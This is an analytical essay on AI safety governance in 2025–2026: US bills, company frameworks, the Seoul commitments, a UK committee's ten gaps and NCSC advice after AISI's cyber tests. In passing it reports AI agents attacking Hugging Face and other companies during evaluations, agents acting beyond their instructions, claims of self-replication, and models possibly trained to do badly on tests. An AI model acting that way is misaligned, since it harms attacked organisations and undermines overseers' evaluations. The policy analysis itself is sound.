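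China's September 2025 framework is guidance from a national standards committee. It covers loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, and it suggests grading risks by how people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. The power to stop a release comes from binding rules adopted in 2023, which require companies to pass a security assessment and register many public chatbots before launch. Those checks have focused mostly on the content chatbots produce, so regulators who can block a model may still know little about its ability to attack a network.

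### The bills before Congress

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have instead agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

Members of Congress have put forward three more ambitious proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ in how much they leave to the developer:

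| | Who sets the threshold | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government, if a model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | In effect the government, by granting or refusing approval | Independent verification organisations | The government, whose approval every advanced model needs |
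| SAFE AI Act | The government, through safety standards | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, shows in detail how such a law could work. It takes its figures of 50 people and $1 billion from California's law, SB 53, and fills two of that law's gaps. Help with a "cyber weapon" counts even if a person directs the attack, and a loss of control is a reportable incident even if nobody gets hurt.

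Under its unusual standard for acceptable risk, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic losses. Suppose a model has a 5% chance each year of causing a $20 billion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. It passes if its benefits are worth $3 billion a year, but an equally dangerous model with benefits of $500 million a year fails. This standard lets regulators weigh benefits such as medical research against risks such as epidemics, but it sets no upper limit on risk, so a model with large enough benefits could pass despite almost any danger. It also gives developers a reason to exaggerate the benefits.

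The largest developers would have to be assessed by government-licensed private verification organisations. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had checked fell short, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This incentive is sensible but may be weak for rare disasters. If careless checking left a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, the verifier would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. The government would therefore have to check the verifiers' work instead of waiting for their mistakes to become visible.

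The July text defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lets the regulator raise that figure by regulation, but not lower it. The regulator must consider advances in efficiency, yet these are a reason to lower the threshold. Mandatory verification is also limited to companies with both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a well-funded start-up with no sales would be exempt.

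Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require a licence for every advanced model, which would remove the need to decide when to intervene. Developers could no longer release a model and dispute objections afterwards, but a slow regulator would delay useful models, including those that companies need to defend themselves.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the most demanding proposal and the only one with a sponsor from each party. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues add that CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set amount of human oversight,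 which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models' unintended actions harm others.

Apart from the emergency power, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of software tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times in that period, so the rules would first apply to models that can complete tasks 32 times as long as today's models can.

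Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model.

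The word "imminent" is the main problem. A test before release can show that a model would help someone make a weapon, but rarely that a particular person is about to use it. Taken literally, the standard would let the government act on intelligence about an attacker but rarely on a capability evaluation.

### Microsoft's proposal

Microsoft develops its own models and supplies computing to other developers. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes that the law require government testing of models at the "true frontier" before release. Developers would still run their own tests, and qualified outsiders would check them, with more scrutiny as the risk grew. Governments would draw on industry practice but have the final say on standards.

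The company also wants limits on autonomous AI research that become stricter as models need less human direction. For other dangerous capabilities, legislators would give governments a sequence of powers in advance. A regulator could first demand information or more tests, then require safeguards or conditions on release, and if necessary restrict access to computing power. This resembles an if-then commitment, except that a public authority would decide when the condition had been met.

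Microsoft argues more firmly for testing than for prohibition. In one heading it calls for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, but in the summary it calls only for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put them off-limits. It names no capability level that would trigger a ban. The proposal is still significant because a large developer is asking governments to take over part of a decision that developers now make themselves. It would first burden whichever developer had the most capable model, which in December 2026 meant Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

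### Who should write the threshold

Companies know in advance what a statutory threshold requires of them, and none of them can change it when a release is due. It also becomes outdated, because legislators may need years to amend it. A developer can revise its own threshold in weeks, whether because a new danger has appeared or because the old threshold has become inconvenient. Anthropic's 2026 revisions illustrate both possibilities, since they clarified some definitions but also dropped the promise to pause.

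How quickly a threshold becomes outdated depends on what it measures. At 3% annual inflation, California's $1 billion figure will be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years, while its figure of 50 people will not change. A compute threshold can become outdated within a few years as training methods improve. Capability thresholds fall somewhere in between, because a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen will be dangerous for as long as the pathogen is, but the tests for that ability may be useful for only a year.

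Legislators can therefore safely specify in statute the harm they want to prevent. They could also set an acceptable probability for that harm, which SB 53 does not do. Compute thresholds belong in regulations, where an official can raise or lower them. A regulator with access to the models needs to revise capability levels and tests even more often.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the most important duties in a proposed federal framework, including evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, relied on methods that do not yet exist. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes the same observation but concludes that the government should license private verifiers to draw investment and talent into building the tests.

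A regulator can act on an alarming result even though nobody can yet certify a model as safe. It could require, for example, that any model able to take over a hardened test network in most attempts, such as the network AISI already has, have specified safeguards before release. This rule would miss many dangers, and developers might train their models to do badly on the test, but a company could not remove the rule by editing its own framework.

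If developers keep the right to set thresholds, legislators could still control when changes take effect. A company could tighten a threshold immediately but would have to wait, say, 90 days before relaxing one, unless a regulator agreed that the old version was a mistake. SB 53 has no such delay. A rule like this would have prevented Anthropic from narrowing its security standard in May 2025, days before Claude Opus 4 became the first model that had to meet it.

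## What policymakers have done with the assessments

Governments have turned few evaluations or scientific reviews into law. More often they respond in one of three weaker ways, the weakest of which is to endorse a report. More than 30 countries and international organisations came close to endorsing the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* when they nominated experts to advise on it, which did not commit them to anything.

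A minister may also cite an assessment to justify a policy. In October 2026 the British minister for AI told Parliament that AISI's work had shown why independent scrutiny matters, and that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). An agency may go further and change its operational advice, as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did in December 2026 after one of AISI's tests. A binding duty is stronger than any of these because a court or regulator can enforce it. California's SB 53 is an example with a documented link to an assessment, since the law's main idea came from an expert report that the governor commissioned.

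### Cause or coincidence

A decision that follows an assessment might have happened anyway. If *p*₁ is the chance of the decision with the assessment and *p*₀ the chance without it, and the assessment never makes the decision less likely, then the share of such decisions that the assessment caused is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

A quick and specific response is easier to trace to its cause than a law passed years later, as two invented examples illustrate. Suppose a country has a 40% chance of passing an AI law within two years, and a scientific review raises this to 50%. Only one in five of the laws passed after such reviews would be due to them. Now suppose an agency has a 3% chance of issuing a security warning on any given day, but a 90% chance on the day of an alarming test result. About 97% of the warnings issued on such days would be due to the test results.

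To estimate *p*₀, one needs to know what the government intended before the assessment. A draft that changed after the assessment would be good evidence, especially if nothing else important happened between the two versions. The best evidence would be a rule, adopted in advance, that a particular test result triggers a particular measure. The European Union and South Korea have rules of this kind for training compute, but not for test results.

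By this standard, California's report probably had more effect on the law's content than on whether a law passed. The legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, before the governor vetoed it and asked for the report. The report's most plausible contribution is the law's emphasis on transparency.

Britain's change of tone in 2026 is harder to explain. In April, Narayan said in an answer that regulation should mostly apply where people use AI, and that AISI's role was to gather evidence for government decisions (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By October he was warning that companies' own judgement was not enough. In between, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In September, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to ask Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient "in light of this incident" (House of Commons,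 *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Her questions on AI safety were about the attack, and the October statement also focused on agents that act beyond their instructions. Real incidents seem to have influenced ministers more than any review did, although AISI's earlier work may have helped them understand what had happened.

### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul co-hosted by Britain and South Korea, 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement on severe AI risks. They agreed to work towards shared thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. Their examples of such risks included models that help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

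Sixteen companies made a separate promise, which others joined later. Each would publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk by the Paris summit, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

The companies delivered more than the governments. Twelve had published frameworks by the end of 2025, though almost none stated how much risk they would accept, and the companies remained free to change the wording. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, recounts that Anthropic originally set its threshold for chemical and biological weapons at a model that could "significantly help" certain groups. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that a new model met this wording "under a very literal reading", but said the model fell short of the risk the threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold in May.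 Correcting a badly worded threshold is reasonable, but here one company decided both where to set the threshold and whether its own model had crossed it. CeSIA, a French non-profit, concluded that safety thresholds can't serve as a minimum standard if each laboratory can change its own.

Governments arrived at the Paris summit in February 2025 without shared thresholds. According to a post on the OECD's AI website, participants in the workshop that AISI and the OECD held there saw companies converging on similar risks, but warned against groupthink and against applying one standard to risks with very different evidence behind them. They did not settle how to measure each kind of threshold, how to stop companies from gaming it, or what to do when a model crosses it. Governments had promised nine months before the summit to work on these questions.

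In January 2025, before the summit, the new American administration revoked an order that required developers to report models trained with computing power above a set threshold. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's final declaration.

Much of the India summit in February 2026 was about access to AI and its economic benefits, and it produced no shared thresholds either. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. This much smaller group of governments had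 agreed to less than the original group set out to do at Seoul two and a half years earlier.

A call by Finland and Norway for an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" had broader support, with signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission. But Bello points out that states cannot act together on a threshold they have not defined together and may not know a model has crossed.

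Governments would need to agree on a test for self-replication as well as a definition. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China reported that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a red line by replicating themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had. A treaty clause that defined self-replication without specifying a test would have given governments no way to choose between these results.

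Measurement problems explain only part of the delay. California's legislature defined severe harm with figures without waiting for better tests. The 27 countries could have agreed on similar figures and left the methods for later. They may have disagreed about the figures, or been reluctant to adopt a limit that their own companies might one day exceed. That reluctance would matter most in the few countries that have leading developers.

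### Washington's distance and a new name for AI

The United States signed the Seoul statement in 2024 and had a nominee on the panel for the first full *International AI Safety Report*. The 2026 edition does not list the United States on its panel and gives no reason. The most likely explanation is the change of administration in January 2025. The new vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. This explanation is an inference from the government's general conduct and does not show that officials rejected the report's findings.

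American officials use assessments when their own institutions help make them. CAISI and AISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and leading companies have agreed with the White House to hire safety auditors. The United States' absence from the panel probably reflects its view of international bodies more than its view of testing.

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump issued an executive order that calls AI "super intelligence". It describes frontier systems as doing "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". But its definition clause gives the new term the same scope as "artificial intelligence". The US government has been pressing other governments to adopt the name. In October the chair's statement from the International Monetary Fund's steering committee referred to "advanced intelligence technologies" instead of AI.

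Bello objects that the order's definition of "superintelligence" wastes a useful word by applying it to every AI system. Researchers such as Bengio use the word for a future AI that is smarter than people in all areas, which makes it a capability threshold. Under the order's definition, the word can no longer mark a point at which more capable systems need closer checks, and a ban on superintelligence would cover even spam filters.

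Applying the word "superintelligence" to existing systems does limited practical damage, because laws and company frameworks can define thresholds without it. SB 53 uses a number of computing operations, and OpenAI's framework uses a description of cyberattacks. The renaming does more harm in public debate, where a minister who has been told that superintelligence arrived years ago, and reads that it may be dangerous, could easily conclude that the danger had failed to appear.

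### The United Nations and China

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). In July, the UN's scientific panel had criticised developers for setting their risk thresholds without external verification. The panel may have influenced Guterres's call, since independent oversight would answer its criticism, but this is weak evidence because people had been proposing such oversight for years and the summer's incidents gave him another reason to act.

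His deadline is demanding. The Seoul signatories gave themselves nine months to prepare proposals on thresholds alone and failed, even though most were on friendly terms and China had not signed. A global framework would have to include both China and the United States to cover most of the leading developers.

In the same month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

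The *Qiushi* essay goes well beyond the assessment published that November by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, which judged the conditions for a catastrophe too poorly understood for it to rank with present harms. The Chinese Communist Party's top intelligence official has also expressed worries about AI and cyberattacks, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. The *Qiushi* essay makes it safer for Chinese officials to discuss such dangers, but it doesn't set a threshold or bind companies.

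### Ten gaps in Britain's arrangements

The most detailed parliamentary response came from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose 11 members come from three parties. On 13 October 2026 it heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and senior officials appeared last. The next day the committee announced a long-term inquiry (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee published its first report five weeks after the hearing.

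Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety:

1. Nobody has defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds.
2. The government has no statutory power to obtain access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and internal use before release are insufficient.
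5. Developers need not produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They need not report incidents.
7. The government cannot restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights, are insufficient.
9. People harmed by AI lack adequate ways to hold anyone liable and obtain redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit and signed its statement on thresholds, but thirty months later a parliamentary committee found that the government had not defined any. This does not rule out confidential work inside government, but companies cannot comply with thresholds they have not seen.

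Parliament could close several of the other gaps without setting a risk threshold. A duty to report incidents requires a definition of an incident, and whistleblowers need protection whatever level of risk the public accepts. But without a threshold, an official who used a power to halt deployment would have to decide what counts as too dangerous while a company waited to release its product, and would probably face a legal challenge.

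The committee recommends combining five approaches because it considers none sufficient alone. Parliament would pass targeted laws against known risks and place a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. People would get digital rights and remedies for breaches. Misusing a model to cause harm would be a crime, and Britain would seek an international convention on AI safety. The committee has asked for evidence on how to secure such a convention in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency. It also wants the government to publish a strategy explaining how existing and new laws fit together.

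A general duty to prevent harm resembles the rule in British nuclear regulation that operators must reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. It would become outdated more slowly than a list of prohibited abilities, but courts or a regulator would still have to decide how much prevention is enough, so it would only postpone the question in the first gap. The committee insists that such decisions belong to the government, accountable to Parliament.

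Its argument is partly economic. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth in British labour productivity, and argues that people will not adopt technology they don't trust. That may be right, but the estimates do not show that regulation would make people use AI more.

### The government's answer so far

Governments usually have two months to reply to a select committee, so the formal answer is due in January 2027, but the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has already indicated his position. On 6 December he said that domestic legislation could not slow the most advanced AI (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also feared that Britain would lose access to the best models if it imposed restrictions alone (Ingham, 2026, *NCSC head warns AI is exposing years of underinvestment in technology*). A day earlier,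 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for independent testing before models reach the public, but Reynolds resisted making this a legal requirement.

He is right that a British law could not stop an American or Chinese company from training a model. But the committee mostly asks for powers over models that people can use in Britain and for information about those models, and a government can make both a condition of access to its market. The European Union has been able to fine developers since August 2026, so it offers an early test of whether companies would then stay away, although Britain is a smaller market and would be easier to leave.

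Reynolds' position is also hard to reconcile with his own government's actions. In October it proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If it became law, it could close much of the second gap. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address, and the December remarks suggest it still was.

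### From a test result to new advice

On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. The same day, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to reassess their risks.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC considers any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The NCSC's first priority is internet-connected equipment, which organisations should disconnect if it doesn't need to be online and otherwise patch "within hours (rather than days)". The second is old systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. Organisations should replace these or take them offline, and until then assume an intruder may already control them. The last is the rest of the network, where measures include passkeys and tested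 backups. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach similar cyber capability during 2027, which gives organisations a rough deadline.

The NCSC also warned against treating the test result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of the government's basic security standards. It also thought defenders could probably detect such attacks. This reading is fair, because the test had no active defenders and a configuration mistake helped the attacker.

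The link between assessment and response is unusually clear here, because the advice refers to the test and appeared alongside it. AISI had also built its harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC, so the centre did not have to spend weeks deciding whether to trust the result. But the test was not the only basis for the advice, and it probably changed only the urgency and the dates. The NCSC acknowledges that none of the measures are new. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, to which Britain belongs, had warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. In September Martin reported an NCSC official's view that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders.

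The response was also slower than the shared publication date suggests. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and that OpenAI launched it about two weeks before the results came out. Defenders therefore received the advice 18 days after the tests ended. OpenAI's safeguards limited what ordinary customers could do with the model, but an earlier warning would have given defenders more time to prepare in case those safeguards failed.

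A few days later the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that any large organisation without a plan for replacing old technology should put one before its board "by Monday lunch". The test was only one possible reason for his impatience. Ingham reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had just described a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions as "AI-enabled", and Horne had been complaining about "tech on the cheap" since November.

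Several differences help explain why this assessment led to action within weeks while the general reviews have led to little. It concerned one danger, and the agency already responsible for that danger could act without a new law. The agency's advice also carried little risk, since faster patching would help even if AISI had overestimated the models. No single official is responsible for responding to a review that covers biological weapons, loss of control and manipulation, and the stronger measures it might justify could do real harm if the evidence were wrong.

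The NCSC's response put the work on organisations that might be attacked. Thousands of them now have to patch faster because of what a few models can do, and the advice does not change the conditions under which a developer may release the next model. Quick operational advice can reduce the damage from a capability even if no one has decided whether that capability was acceptable.

### Do the reviews get too much attention?

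Some critics think assessments of extreme risk have had too much influence. In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* argued that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and that nearer-term risks deserved more attention. It also argued that fear was holding back Britain's ambitions for AI, as ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* reports. The committee wanted more computing infrastructure, more support for start-ups and action on the use of copyrighted material.

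The Lords wrote before the first *International AI Safety Report* existed, so they were criticising the mood around the Bletchley summit, not the reviews. Part of their case has since weakened. Models have broken into hardened test networks, and agents have attacked real companies during evaluations, so the most serious cyber risks are hard to dismiss as speculation. These incidents do not show how likely AI is to kill very large numbers of people. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

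The sceptics' best evidence comes from actual attacks. By September 2026, according to Martin, software makers had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning in June, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks. If the models were as useful to criminals as their test scores suggest, one might have expected more victims by then. The patches may have prevented some attacks, and criminals may need time to adopt new tools. Both explanations are plausible, but reviewers could use them to explain away any shortfall in attacks, so they should state how many attacks, by what date, would show that they had overestimated the danger.

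Another objection is that attention to distant dangers crowds out present ones. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes people already harmed by AI: women and girls depicted in sexualised deepfakes, prisoners whom software profiles in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and workers whom software flags for discipline without reasonable cause. The committee, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI and that developers can too easily pass liability on to organisations that use their products. AISI, meanwhile, has more than 100 technical specialists to test the most advanced systems. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* also no longer covers bias and privacy, so a government that relied on it alone would learn little about such cases.

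This shows that present harms get too little attention, but it doesn't show that the reviews are the reason. The human rights committee itself describes a government that focuses mainly on economic growth and has also taken important steps on some risks, especially those to national security. A ministry that put growth ahead of a prisoner wrongly profiled by software would probably have done the same even if nobody had tested a model for hacking.

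To show that work on extreme harms crowds out work on present ones, critics would need a case in which officials dropped or delayed a measure against a present harm to work on an extreme one. This is plausible because the two compete for staff and parliamentary time. But some measures would address both kinds of harm. Clearer liability for developers, for example, would help both a worker wrongly flagged for discipline and a company attacked by an escaped agent. The human rights committee and the business committee both identified the lack of clear liability as a problem.
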